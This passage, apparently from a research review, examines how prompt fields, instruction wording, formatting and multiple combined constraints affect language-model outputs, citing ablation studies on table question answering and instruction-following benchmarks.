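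On FeTaQA, the output field had surprisingly little effect on whether the model wrote sentences. Without any output field, the model still scored 17.3, or 82 per cent of the full score. By the formula above, outputs averaging fewer than about seven words could not have scored that high, so the model must have written sentences much of the time. Some of the loss may also come from the missing request for cells, since that request helps on FeTaQA for other reasons.

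Without the task type, the score fell to 0.4. This is the version that still gave short answers when asked for long ones. So the model could produce long answers from "Summarization" without the output field, but not from "long answer" without the task type.

The prompts in this second ablation suggest why. With the task type gone, they looked like this:

- WikiSQL in training: `[Dataset: WikiSQL] [Input: query] [Input: table] [Output: cells] [Output: short answer]`
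- ToTTo in training: `[Dataset: ToTTo] [Output: cells] [Output: long answer]`
- FeTaQA in the test: `[Input: query] [Input: table] [Output: cells] [Output: long answer]`

Apart from the missing dataset name, the FeTaQA configuration differs from the WikiSQL one by a single word, and the question after it looks like a WikiSQL question. The model had plausibly learned to give brief outputs whenever there was a query, though Chen and colleagues don't draw this inference. In training, every question led to a short answer and every claim to one of two labels. The reversed version of ToTTo, which put a sentence in the query field, led to a list of cells. Because no query led to a sentence, the model could fit the training data without relying on the phrase "long answer".

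Redundancy can't be the whole explanation, though, because "Summarization" was also redundant. It occurred only with ToTTo and never with a query, yet the model trained without output fields followed it. Perhaps "Summarization" had a stronger association from pre-training, or was easier to learn than "long answer", which shares a word with "short answer" and "binary answer". The difference could also be due to chance. Chen and colleagues give one score per ablation and don't report how much it would vary if they repeated the training, and Gu and colleagues' translation models varied enormously on unseen directions after nearly identical training.

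The best test would be to give the fully trained model conflicting fields, such as "QA" with "long answer", or "Summarization" with "short answer". Chen and colleagues don't report such a test. Their ablations changed the training as well as the prompt, so the full model might not behave like the ablated models if a user deleted a field.

The pattern is also specific to FeTaQA. On the other four datasets, removing the task type lowered the average by only 0.4 points, from 39.5 to 39.1, while removing the output types lowered it to about 34.3, with an 11-point drop on HybridQA. Without output types, the two versions of WikiSQL had identical prompts, although one required cells and then an answer and the other required only an answer. This may have made the expected output ambiguous for any question about a table. So neither field governs the form of the output in general. The task type mattered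 for choosing between a phrase and a sentence, and the output type apparently mattered for choosing between an answer with cells and one without.

### Adding and removing fields at test time

Chen and colleagues also changed the prompts of a trained model without retraining it, which is closer to what a user would do. When they deleted the request for cells from the FeTaQA prompt, the model skipped the cells and wrote only the answer. Its BLEU score also dropped by a large margin, because the model normally writes its answer after the cells and can use them.

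The input fields mattered much less. On the three datasets with both a table and a passage, the average score was 39.5 with all the fields, 39.1 without the passage field, 38.8 without the table field, and 37.6 with neither. The HybridQA score even rose slightly without the table field. Chen and colleagues take the drop from 39.5 to 37.6 as evidence that the model can combine input fields it has only seen separately. That interpretation is reasonable, but the effect is small, probably because the table and the passage were still in the prompt with their own markers, which made the fields largely redundant.

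Chen and colleagues trained the model to give only a verdict on TabFact claims. In the most impressive composition, they added the request for cells to the prompt, so that the model would also list its evidence. For a claim that the top two teams in a figure-skating championship were from North America, the model listed the pairs from Canada and the United States and then gave the verdict "entailed".

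Three of the researchers rated 50 randomly chosen outputs of this kind:

| | Full | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance: are the listed cells useful for checking the claim? | 72% | 10% | 18% |
| Completeness: are all the necessary cells there? | 34% | 48% | 18% |

The paper's introduction gives the share of highly relevant cells as more than 80 per cent, but that figure includes partly relevant ones. With only 50 outputs, the true share of fully relevant ones could be between about 58 and 83 per cent. Still, the model had never listed cells for a fact-checking task, and the result is much better than for "long answer" without the task type.

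The training data may explain the difference. WikiSQL appeared in two versions with the same questions and tables, and only the request for cells in the prompt showed whether the output should list them. The model did not need "long answer" in the same way, because no table and question appeared with a long answer in one example and a short one in another. This explanation is also an inference, but it agrees with the translation experiments, in which tags worked better on new combinations once the same input had appeared with different tags.

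A list of relevant cells doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. One claim concerned a golfer's record at four tournaments, with a total of 28 events. The model listed a single cell containing the number 4 and wrongly rejected the claim. Chen and colleagues point out that a reader can use the cells to spot such a mistake. But they rated only the cells, so we don't know whether asking for evidence changed how accurate the verdicts were.

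### Entangled and pluggable configurations

The short answers on FeTaQA led Chen and colleagues to question how much each field influences the model. They described task configurations as "entangled with the full model parameters" and left to future work pluggable configurations that each control a more atomic function.

Their evidence supports a narrower claim than their wording, which is that the effect of "long answer" depends on which other fields the model trained with. This is a form of entanglement, and it matters to anyone who wants to change one setting and leave the rest alone. But the researchers did not examine the parameters or activations, so the experiment doesn't show where in the network the fields interact, or whether they share more of it than they need to. A network could have a separate mechanism for long answers and still fail here because a question activates the mechanism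 for short ones more strongly.

The proposal also doesn't specify what counts as an atomic function. In these experiments, the request for cells comes closest to being one, since the researchers could add it to one task and remove it from another, but removing it made the FeTaQA answers worse. Even a field that users can freely add or remove may have side effects, because later parts of an output depend on earlier ones. Later researchers have tried to build more separable settings into the model's parameters.

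It's unclear how far the result extends to current systems. Both models were very small by today's standards, they trained only on English table and passage tasks, and the tests covered very few new combinations. A general-purpose chat model has seen questions with answers of every length, so its training doesn't tie questions to two-word replies. For FeTaQA, *Efficient Table QA via TableGrid Navigation and Progressive Inference Prompting* (2026) simply instructs the model in writing to answer in a single sentence, as short as possible.

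Specialised fine-tuning can still weaken control over output format. *Towards Better Understanding Table Instruction Tuning* (2025) evaluated models fine-tuned on table tasks and noted that they may not follow an instruction to answer in JSON. The researchers therefore let the models answer in any form and used another language model, Claude Haiku 3.5, to extract the answers. This workaround is practical for evaluation, but a developer whose software needs JSON would have to deal with the models' failure to follow the format instruction.

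### SchemaPro, Macaw and ProQA

Chen and colleagues name three earlier systems that build prompts from fields. They say their own work differs by focusing on tables and combining fields from different tasks at test time. However, work on two of the earlier systems also includes evidence on new combinations, and that evidence conflicts.

*Improving Task Generalization via Unified Schema Prompt* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2022) presents SchemaPro, which has fields for the general type of task, the specific dataset and the expected output, and puts a key in front of each part of the input, such as the passage or the question. The model learns the keys and the values of the task fields as vectors during training, so nobody has to write them in words. On 16 new datasets of familiar types, SchemaPro averaged 49.15 without further training, compared with 40.86 for the better of two versions with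 written prompts. Removing the field for the general type of task lowered the average on eight of these datasets from 50.6 to 47.1. Performance didn't collapse as it did on FeTaQA, but these datasets didn't require a new combination.

In a separate test, Zhong and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about a passage and to classify a passage using a list of options. They then tested it on a new combination, multiple-choice questions with a passage, a question and options. SchemaPro averaged 31.0 per cent over six datasets, against 30.0 for written prompts. This is close to guessing on most of the datasets. On PIQA, for example, where each question has two options, SchemaPro scored 49.5. After training on 32 examples from each dataset, SchemaPro averaged 37.7 and written prompts 32.4. Learning the parts separately evidently helped the model learn the combined task, but it couldn't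 do that task without examples.

The results for Macaw look better. Tafjord and Clark (2021), in *General-Purpose Question-Answering with Macaw*, trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 model on prompts that list the desired outputs before the inputs, as in `$answer$; $explanation$; $question$ = Which surface is best for rollerskating?` The prompts use five kinds of slot (context, question, options, answer and explanation), most of which can be either an input or an output. In the final stage alone, the model trained on about twenty arrangements of these slots, with the order scrambled. The same science question could call for just an answer in one example and an answer with an explanation in another, so the model had to use the list of outputs.

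Tafjord and Clark report that Macaw reliably handled arrangements it hadn't trained on. Given only the answer "elephant", it wrote the question "Which animal has the largest ears?" and an explanation. Given "car battery", it wrote a question about what a car needs to start, with four options that included both a car radio and a car radio antenna. These are selected examples, so they don't establish a success rate, and Macaw was over ten times as large as Chen and colleagues' larger model. But the results fit the idea that fields combine better if training has already mixed them in many ways. Training on several arrangements also did little harm to scores, since on all seven datasets an intermediate model trained this way came within two points of one trained on a single arrangement.

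The third system, ProQA (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2022), is the closest to a pluggable design. It is a question-answering model with fields for the format, the dataset and the domain, each with a set of learned vectors that developers can store and load again. The researchers trained ProQA on a few examples of task A and then on a few of task B. Its performance on task A dropped by an average of 9.9 per cent with the vectors for task B still in place, and by 4.3 per cent when they put the stored vectors for task A back.

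The worst case was a move from extracting answers to composing them freely, where restoring the stored vectors reduced the loss from 26.2 to 10.6 per cent. The vectors were unchanged, so the remaining loss must come from changes to the parameters that all the tasks share.

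## Written instructions: which words count, and how much wording matters

Written instructions are harder to test part by part than a field such as "long answer", which a researcher can delete to see what changes. A single paragraph may describe the material, the action, the allowed answers and some exceptions, and its writer usually expects the model to act on all of them.

Researchers test this expectation by removing, simplifying or falsifying parts of an instruction and checking whether the model's score changes. If a model does equally well with an instruction for a different task, it probably wasn't relying on what the instruction meant. Changing the instruction only at test time shows which words a trained model uses. Some researchers instead retrain the model on the altered instructions, which shows how well it can perform without the missing words, even if it would have used them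 had they been included.

A score can also stay unchanged because the instruction is redundant. Most of these experiments gave the model solved examples of the task, which can reveal what to do. The instruction then adds no information, like a language tag that always matches the language of the input.

### Misleading and irrelevant templates

In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (2021), Webson and Pavlick wrote more than 30 templates for one task, deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). There were five kinds of template:

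| Kind | Example of what accompanied the two sentences |
|---|---|
| Instructive | "Are we justified in saying that" |
| Moderately misleading | "Can that be paraphrased as" |
| Extremely misleading | "is this a sports news?" |
| Irrelevant | a remark about boiling fish flakes for stock |
| Null | nothing |

They trained several models on up to 256 labelled examples, using one template at a time, with "yes" and "no" as the answers. GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) instead received 16 examples in its prompt. Every model learned about as fast from the irrelevant templates as from the instructive ones. The models weren't just ignoring the extra text, however, because most did worse with at least one kind of misleading template, and null templates were generally the worst.

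This makes sense because each model saw the same template with every example. The template could not help the model tell examples apart, and the labels were enough to reveal the task.

The results without any examples are harder to explain away. T0++, a version of T0 trained on more datasets, scored 78 per cent when the question was whether the text was grammatical, the same as with a proper instruction. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that judged grammar would have answered yes every time and scored 52.7 per cent. T0++ scored 72 per cent when a complaint about Middle English inflections replaced the question. But T0++ was the only model whose scores without examples differed significantly between the instructive templates and every other kind. The T0 model of the same size, trained on fewer datasets, did not score significantly differently with instructive templates than with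 moderately misleading ones.

The choice of answer words mattered much more than the template. With 32 examples and a good instruction, the small model ALBERT had a median accuracy 22.2 points higher when "yes" meant that the premise implied the hypothesis than when "no" meant this. T0 also learned faster from a misleading question with "yes" and "no" as answers than from a correct instruction with "cat" and "dog". A person could work out what "cat" and "dog" meant from a few examples, so Webson and Pavlick doubted that the models used instructions as people do. They acknowledged that accuracy can't measure understanding directly, since someone who understood an instruction might still find the task too hard or ignore the instruction.

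### Which parts of a definition can go

Two studies in 2023 examined longer instructions using Natural Instructions, a collection of more than 800 English tasks, each with a written definition. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) trained T5 models with 770 million parameters on either the full definitions or simplified ones. The simplified definitions contained only the list of allowed answers for classification tasks and were empty for most other tasks. The prompts also included two solved examples. On new tasks, models trained and tested with simplified definitions did almost as well as those with full definitions, whether training included 10 or 800 examples per task.

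Kung and Peng also compared the trained model with random guessing. Before training, the model got 12.78 per cent of the classification answers exactly right, and only 27 per cent of its outputs were allowed answers. Training on a single example per task raised these figures to 43 and 97 per cent. A program that picked an allowed answer at random scored 42.6 per cent, so nearly all of this improvement could have come from learning which answers were allowed. Training on 200 examples per task raised the score to 52 per cent, more than guessing alone would achieve.

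Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a more varied set of 52,000 instructions, relied more on the definitions. When the researchers simplified the definitions only at test time, its score fell from 44.4 to 34.8 on tasks that require free text, but only from 45.1 to 41.7 on classification tasks.

Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023), in *Did You Read the Instructions?*, looked more closely at which sentences mattered. They sorted the definitions' content into eight types, such as descriptions of the input, the action and the possible labels, then retrained models without particular types. The Rouge-L scores below measure word overlap with a reference answer on tasks held out of training. All prompts included two solved examples.

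| Definition in training and test | Text kept | T5, 770 million | T5, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 100% | 47.6 | 53.6 |
| No description of the input | 67% | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| No extra detail on input or output | 56% | 48.0 | 52.2 |
| No labels or label meanings | 80% | 43.6 | 43.9 |
| Full, with the words shuffled | 100% | 45.3 | 48.6 |
| Structured metadata only | – | 46.8 | 53.2 |
| None | 0% | 43.6 | 44.3 |

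Removing the label information, a fifth of the text, lowered the score as much as removing the whole definition. Whether the list of labels or their meanings mattered more depended on whether the labels had appeared in training. If they had, removing the list made no difference, but removing the meanings lowered the score by 13.2 points. Many tasks use "yes" and "no", so the model presumably needs the definition to interpret "yes". If the labels were new, removing the list lowered the score by 15.9 points and removing the meanings lowered it by 6.1.

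The structured metadata gave the task's category, domain, type of reasoning and list of labels, much like the fields Chen and colleagues used for tables. On the larger model, it worked almost as well as the full definition. Yin and colleagues also shortened the definitions for models that had trained on the full ones. Their algorithm deleted a phrase whenever the score on 100 examples didn't fall. It removed about 60 per cent of the text for the larger model, whose score on other examples of the same tasks rose from 50.3 to 53.1. The algorithm needed the correct answers to choose its deletions, though, so this doesn't show that a user could know in advance which words to leave out.

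In all three studies, information about the output mattered most, probably because the input already shows what kind of material it is. A definition that begins "You will be given two pieces of text" adds little when the two pieces follow, but nothing in them shows whether the answer should be "yes", "entailment" or "b". Chen and colleagues' table models likewise did far worse without the output fields than without the input fields.

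These models were small, and the larger of the two T5 models already used the rest of the definition more. It lost about two points without the description of the input, while the smaller model did slightly better without it. Webson and Pavlick's most striking result almost certainly doesn't apply to current chat models, because they would be of little use if they answered a question about grammar by judging whether one sentence implies another.

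### Layout and wording

A model can use the meaning of an instruction and still respond to features that have nothing to do with meaning. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied only the layout of prompts. They wrote a grammar that generates equivalent formats by changing capital letters, spaces, the marks between a field and its text, and the numbering of options. "Passage:" might become "PASSAGE" followed by a dash, for instance, while the passage and the instruction stay the same. If m(p, D) is the accuracy with format p on dataset D, the spread is

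spread = max m(p, D) − min m(p, D),

taken over all the formats tested. It can only grow as researchers try more formats.

With ten random formats for each of 53 tasks, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points. The spread reached 76 points on one task with LLaMA-2-13B. GPT-3.5, tested through its public interface on 320 formats, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Larger models, more examples in the prompt and instruction training didn't eliminate the effect.

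A good format for one model was often a bad one for another, so comparing models using a single format can be misleading. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least two points, there was a 14 per cent chance that a different format would put the other model ahead by at least two points.

Training on varied instructions helps reduce a model's sensitivity to wording. Xu, Shen and Huang (2022), in *MULTIINSTRUCT*, fine-tuned OFA, a model for images and text, on tasks with either one or five instructions each. They defined sensitivity as the standard deviation of a model's score across instructions divided by its mean score, averaged over tasks. With five instructions instead of one, sensitivity fell from 24.62 to 10.45 and average performance rose from 42.81 to 47.82. The higher scores explain only a small part of the drop in sensitivity. Scores on some tasks still varied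 widely with the wording. On questions answered by specifying a region of an image, the model trained with five instructions scored 64.3 with the best wording but averaged only 47.2 across wordings.

Training on varied templates seems to reduce sensitivity to wording only partly, at least in small models. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, trained four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets, each with several templates, and tested them on other kinds of task. The most reliable method, also one of the simplest, used many templates but only one in each training batch. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, it raised the average score on the worst template from 0.210 to 0.363. But under every method, the gap between the best and worst templates was 40 to 57 per cent of performance.

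Two other, more elaborate methods rarely did better. One penalises a model when its output probabilities differ between wordings. It gave the two Llama models the most consistent probabilities on data similar to the training data, but this advantage disappeared on new kinds of task. The other trains a model to produce similar activations for equivalent prompts and different ones for prompts that only look alike. This worked even on new tasks for activations measured over the answer's tokens, but it gave little or no advantage for those measured at the end of the prompt.

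Sadrieh and Štefánik also compared the parameter changes that different templates called for. Templates for the same task called for conflicting changes to 57 to 64 per cent of the parameters. Overall, the changes were still partly aligned, with an average cosine similarity of 0.54, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. This is direct evidence that wordings compete for shared parameters during training, but it doesn't show that the same parameters cause the differences at test time. Testing that would require experiments on activations.

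### How much of the effect comes from scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity is an artefact of how researchers score answers. Multiple-choice tests often use log-likelihood scoring, in which software compares the probabilities the model gives to the options, such as "A" and "B", and counts the most probable as its choice, without having the model write an answer. If a template makes the model likely to begin with an explanation, these probabilities may be a poor predictor of the answer it would eventually give. Other tests compare the output with a reference too strictly and reject correct answers in an unexpected form.

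The researchers tested seven models with 12 templates and had another language model judge whether each written answer matched the correct one. On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 ranged from 25 to 90 per cent under log-likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (They report a range of 17 points with the judge, but 12 scores with so small a standard deviation can't differ by more than about 2.3 points, so they probably meant 1.7.) The ranking of models was also much more stable with the judge. On mathematics problems, where the original scoring software already recognised equivalent expressions, scores varied little between templates even without the judge.

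Kung and Peng had found a similar problem two years earlier. T0 scored 34.0 per cent on their classification tasks, worse than guessing, because over a third of its outputs weren't allowed answers. When they restricted T0 to allowed answers, it scored 51.3 per cent.

This argument seems right about many of the largest spreads, including some in Sclar and colleagues' study, which mainly used probabilities to choose among the options. Their spreads were even larger when they checked the beginning of the written answer instead, but that method is also strict about form. The gaps Sadrieh and Štefánik found may be partly an artefact too, because Rouge-L depends on an answer's wording.

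However, both the form and the content of an answer matter for control. When a lenient judge ignores errors of form, the model still makes them, but they don't lower its score.

Stable averages can also hide changes in individual answers. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 50 questions from each dataset under all 12 templates. Across the six datasets, 73 per cent of questions were either right every time or wrong every time. On GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, the figure was only 52 per cent. Gemma-2 was probably guessing on many of these, and the gains and losses largely cancelled out in its average. Stable averages are therefore more reassuring for someone comparing models than for someone asking a single question once.

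Models used as judges can also be sensitive to how their instructions are worded. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 models 880 items to assess, with two equivalent wordings of each instruction. They also repeated the same wording, because a judge can change its verdict by chance. When the judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, agreement was 18.1 percentage points lower between wordings than between repeats. The difference was 5.7 points for judging whether a statement was true, and 3.4 to 4.5 points for choosing the better of two texts. Claude Opus 4.7 changed its rating of 26 per cent of the summaries when the instruction was reworded, compared with 8 per cent when the wording stayed the same.

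So researchers can't assume that an AI judge is neutral. But this doesn't undermine Hua and colleagues' main result. Their judge compared each answer with a reference answer, which is much easier than rating coherence, and its own instruction didn't change between templates. An unreliable judge would probably have added variation to the scores instead of hiding it, and human checks agreed closely with the judge's verdicts.

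### Wording effects in newer models

Better scoring doesn't eliminate the effect in more capable models. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks and required the models to write the letter of their answer. The figures below are percentage-point drops in accuracy for the most harmful change of each type, averaged over the benchmarks. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning.

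| Model | Typos and other word-level changes | Extra spaces, line breaks or quotation marks around the prompt | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Characters added around the prompt barely affected the two commercial models but lowered the smallest Llama model's score by more than 20 points. Typos and missing or merged words harmed all the models by similar amounts. These changes mostly affect the material rather than the control signal. A badly damaged question is also harder for people, although the researchers checked that nearly all the altered questions still contained the information needed to answer them.

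Romanou and colleagues also estimated how often individual answers changed. The variance due to wording is the average of p(1 − p) over all questions, where p is the share of a question's versions that the model answers correctly. This made up more than a quarter of the total variance for the commercial models and about half for most of the open ones. Suppose a model is right 90 per cent of the time, so that its total variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If a quarter of that, 0.0225, is due to wording, two random versions of a question would give different results in about 4.5 per cent of cases, which is twice 0.0225. The true effect of wording may be smaller, because the researchers ran each version only once and couldn't separate the effect from chance variation in the model's answers.

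Written reasoning only partly offsets the effect of changes in wording. For Claude Opus 4.5, it reduced the average loss from word-level changes only slightly, from 2.79 to 2.38 points. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) found a larger remaining gap for the older GPT-4o on 100 school mathematics problems. Step-by-step reasoning raised its accuracy from 42 to 90 per cent, but typos reduced this to 70 per cent.

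Careful paraphrases usually have little effect on the overall behaviour of recent models. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), which studies how models choose between two urgent problems, used one model to rewrite its questions and two others to check that the meaning was the same. Across 262 accepted rewrites, none of the four models tested showed a statistically reliable shift in its choices. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of whether models misuse what they remember about a user, includes a similar check with 50 samples. Rewording changed the rate at which memories intruded where they didn't belong from 36 to 34 per cent for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 68 to 76 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, where the eight-point change is only four cases. Both results concern overall rates, so individual answers may have changed more often.

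Predicting which wording will work best is still difficult. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) concludes from 132,000 prompt variants that technical terms from the subject and explicit statements of what to do make results more stable. An automatic prompt-rewriter based on these patterns reduced variation in code-generation performance by up to 40.7 per cent. The finding about explicit statements contrasts with that of Yin and colleagues, whose algorithm could delete about half of the text describing the action without lowering scores. Newer models may make more use of such text, though the two studies also measured different things. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that models can write alternative versions of a prompt without being able to tell which will be most effective. A developer who needs a dependable prompt therefore still has to test it on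 the model that will use it.

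## Combining several settings in one prompt

Most prompts contain more than one setting. A user may want a reply in French, under 50 words and without bullet points, and a reply that breaks any of these conditions may be useless. A model that reliably follows each setting when given alone can still fail to follow them all together, partly because each added setting is another chance to fail.

Suppose setting i holds with probability pᵢ, and whether one setting holds has no bearing on the others. The probability that all k of them hold is then

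P(all) = p₁ · p₂ · … · p_k.

If a model follows each setting 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it follows two together 81 per cent of the time, three 73 per cent and ten 35 per cent. To follow all ten together 90 per cent of the time, it would have to follow each one about 99 per cent of the time.

Multiplying the success rates of the individual settings gives the share of answers that would follow all of them if failures were independent. The real share can differ a lot. With ten settings, each followed in 90 per cent of answers, it could be as high as 90 per cent, if all the failures occurred in the same answers, or as low as zero, if every answer contained exactly one failure. The individual rates may also change when the settings appear together.

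### Do instructions interfere with each other?

*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) added between one and ten instructions to each of 216 writing tasks, such as an exact number of bullet points or a ban on commas. The instructions were compatible with each other, and a program checked whether each one was followed. The table gives percentages for four of the models. The last two columns are approximate because they are an average rate raised to the tenth power.

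| Model | One instruction alone | Each of ten | All ten | Baseline from the "alone" rate | Baseline from the "each of ten" rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high effort | 100 | 98 | 78 | 100 | 82 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95 | 93 | 48 | 60 | 48 |
| GPT-4o | 94 | 85 | 21 | 54 | 20 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91 | 74 | 4 | 39 | 5 |

Harada and colleagues refined this prediction by multiplying the success rates of the particular instructions in each prompt. For prompts with ten instructions, the prediction was off by an average of 34 percentage points when they measured each instruction's success rate on its own, but by only 2 points when they measured it alongside nine other instructions.

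The score falls because each instruction becomes less reliable when others accompany it, which is a form of entanglement, and because the remaining failures accumulate roughly as the baseline predicts.

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 newer models on up to 12 constraints and also found that failures on different constraints were almost unrelated. The average correlation between failures on two constraints was 0.067, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the two always fail together. The main exceptions were constraints that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, an answer with the wrong number of sentences tends to fail both a sentence count and an acrostic.

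GPT-5.5 did best, but it met every constraint less than half the time once there were seven. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half at three or fewer. The limit is rising, though, since GPT-5.2 fell below half at two.

The pooled averages fit the independence baseline less well than the correlations suggest. With eight constraints, the models met each one 40.7 per cent of the time on average and all eight 5.7 per cent of the time. A single model that met each constraint independently at that average rate would meet all eight less than 0.1 per cent of the time. Pooling strong and weak models probably explains much of the difference. Under independence, a model that meets each constraint 90 per cent of the time would meet all eight 43 per cent of the time, and a few such models can raise the average considerably.

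In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) placed up to three format rules in conversations of four to ten user turns. On average, 14 models met every rule in 33.4 per cent of tasks with one rule, 20.5 per cent with two and 12.5 per cent with three. They met individual rules between 33.4 and 40.1 per cent of the time, regardless of how many rules the task had. If models met each rule independently, even the highest of these rates would mean meeting every rule in only 16 per cent of tasks with two rules and 6 per cent with three, so failures must have clustered in some of the answers.

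However, Xu and colleagues kept only tasks that a strong model had solved in at least one of eight attempts. This filter would have removed many of the hardest combinations, which may be why adding rules didn't make each one harder to follow. Conversation length made no detectable difference, and models followed rules from the first turn as often as recent ones, so forgetting is unlikely to have caused the failures, at least in conversations this short.

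Models are much better at following broader requests, such as keeping to a persona or a tone. They met 90.6 per cent of these requests when each was counted separately, but the average task contained 6.8 of them, and the share of tasks in which models met every one ranged from 53.0 to 76.5 per cent.

Extra attempts at a prompt help less than they would if each were independent, because a model tends to repeat its failure on the same prompt. When Vasileva gave three models five tries at each prompt and counted the best one, they could handle one or two more constraints, about two-fifths of the gain that independent tries would have produced. Telling models to plan first had no consistent effect, but in tests by Xu and colleagues, reasoning before the answer raised the score of Qwen3.5 27B from 22.3 to 37.6 per cent. The three models that Vasileva asked to plan may already have been reasoning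 in this way.

### Prompts with dozens of rules

System prompts in commercial products can contain far more than ten rules. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) gave 20 models between 10 and 500 keywords to include in a text, according to Eliav's *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026). The strongest models performed steadily up to a certain number of keywords and then declined more sharply.

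Eliav ran a similar test on newer models, giving them 10 to 160 rules for a short essay. Five rules were always present. They set a word-count range, the number of paragraphs, the first word and the closing sentence, and banned exclamation marks. Each of the other rules required or banned a particular word. The table gives the percentage of essays that followed every rule.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
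|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 |

Having more rules to break can't alone explain this decline. If Claude Sonnet 5 follows all ten rules 93.8 per cent of the time, it should follow four independent sets of ten equally hard rules 77 per cent of the time (0.938⁴), but it did so only 23.8 per cent of the time. The added rules were also simpler on average than the first ten, half of which were the five fixed rules.

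The writing task itself may have become harder. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) points out that when a model has to fit given words into a coherent text, adding words raises both the number of instructions and the difficulty of the task. A fixed-length essay has room for only so many required words. Such tests therefore don't measure a general limit on how many instructions a model can follow.

The effect of constraints also depends on whether they apply to the same text. *LIFT* (2026) used documents whose sections had their own constraints. When the number of constraints per section stayed the same, constraints elsewhere in the document only mildly affected the strongest models, but smaller models continued to get worse.

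Developers who check many rules at once need a reliable method, because the choice of judge can change the result. When Harada and colleagues used GPT-4o instead of a program to judge answers, the share that passed all ten instructions rose from 21 to 66 per cent.

### Conflicting settings

Some combinations fail because two particular settings clash, though the scores can make the number of settings look like the cause. Harada and colleagues also added up to six style rules to 500 Python programming problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed a single rule 96 per cent of the time, but all six together only 1 per cent of the time. Most of the failures came from a limit of 79 characters per line, which the model kept to 97 per cent of the time when it was the only rule and 2 per cent when the other five were present.

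One pair of conflicting rules would be enough to produce this decline. Suppose two of the six rules are almost never satisfied together, and every set of rules is equally common. The model would then fail on almost every set that contains both.

| Rules in the prompt | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets without the clashing pair (%) | 93 | 80 | 60 | 33 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all rules followed (%) | 84 | 67 | 48 | 29 | 1 |

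The scores follow this pattern closely. The rule that the file must include the MIT License notice probably interferes with the line limit. The notice is a standard legal text whose sentences are much longer than 79 characters, so a model that writes them without line breaks violates the limit. Harada and colleagues don't identify the cause, so this is an inference. If it is right, the developer could solve most of the problem by having ordinary software insert the notice.

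In other cases no answer can satisfy both settings. Vasileva wrote 444 prompts of this kind, including some that banned the letter "e" but required the word "telephone". The models included the required word 73 per cent of the time and never avoided the letter. When one constraint banned digits and another required numbers with a certain sum, they obeyed the ban 91 per cent of the time and never produced the sum. In each kind of conflict, all 15 models followed the same constraint, so a user could have predicted which one. But the prompts did not give either constraint priority, and the user may have cared more about the other one.

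### Order and chained tasks

The order of written constraints usually matters little. Vasileva shuffled them and found almost no relation between a constraint's position and whether the models met it. Where the whole list appears can matter more. When Eliav moved 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message, the share of rules followed rose by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and fell by 8.7 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

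Order matters much more when one task works on the result of another. *Towards Zero-Shot Functional Compositionality of Language Models* (Yu, Jeong and colleagues, 2023) studied edits to single sentences, such as changing the tense or removing prepositional phrases. One example is "1,214 cars were sold last year by luxury automakers in the U.S." A model that first makes the sentence active and then removes the prepositional phrase gets "Luxury automakers sold 1,214 cars last year." If it removes the phrase first, it loses the automakers and can't name them in the active sentence. With separate steps, the first order succeeded on 97.5 per cent of sentences and the second on 2.5 per cent.

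Yu and colleagues use "functional compositionality" to mean the ability to carry out two learned tasks in a single step. They trained T5-base on nine edits and tested it on eight pairs of edits. They also tried one version with GPT-2. The table gives the average percentage of outputs that exactly matched the reference.

| Method | Model | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate steps | T5-base | 86.55 |
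| One combined prompt, trained only on single edits | T5-base | 39.31 |
| One combined prompt, also trained on all other pairs | T5-base | 79.57 |
| One combined prompt, also trained on all other pairs | GPT-2 | 50.89 |
| One combined prompt, also trained on the tested pair | T5-base | 87.59 |

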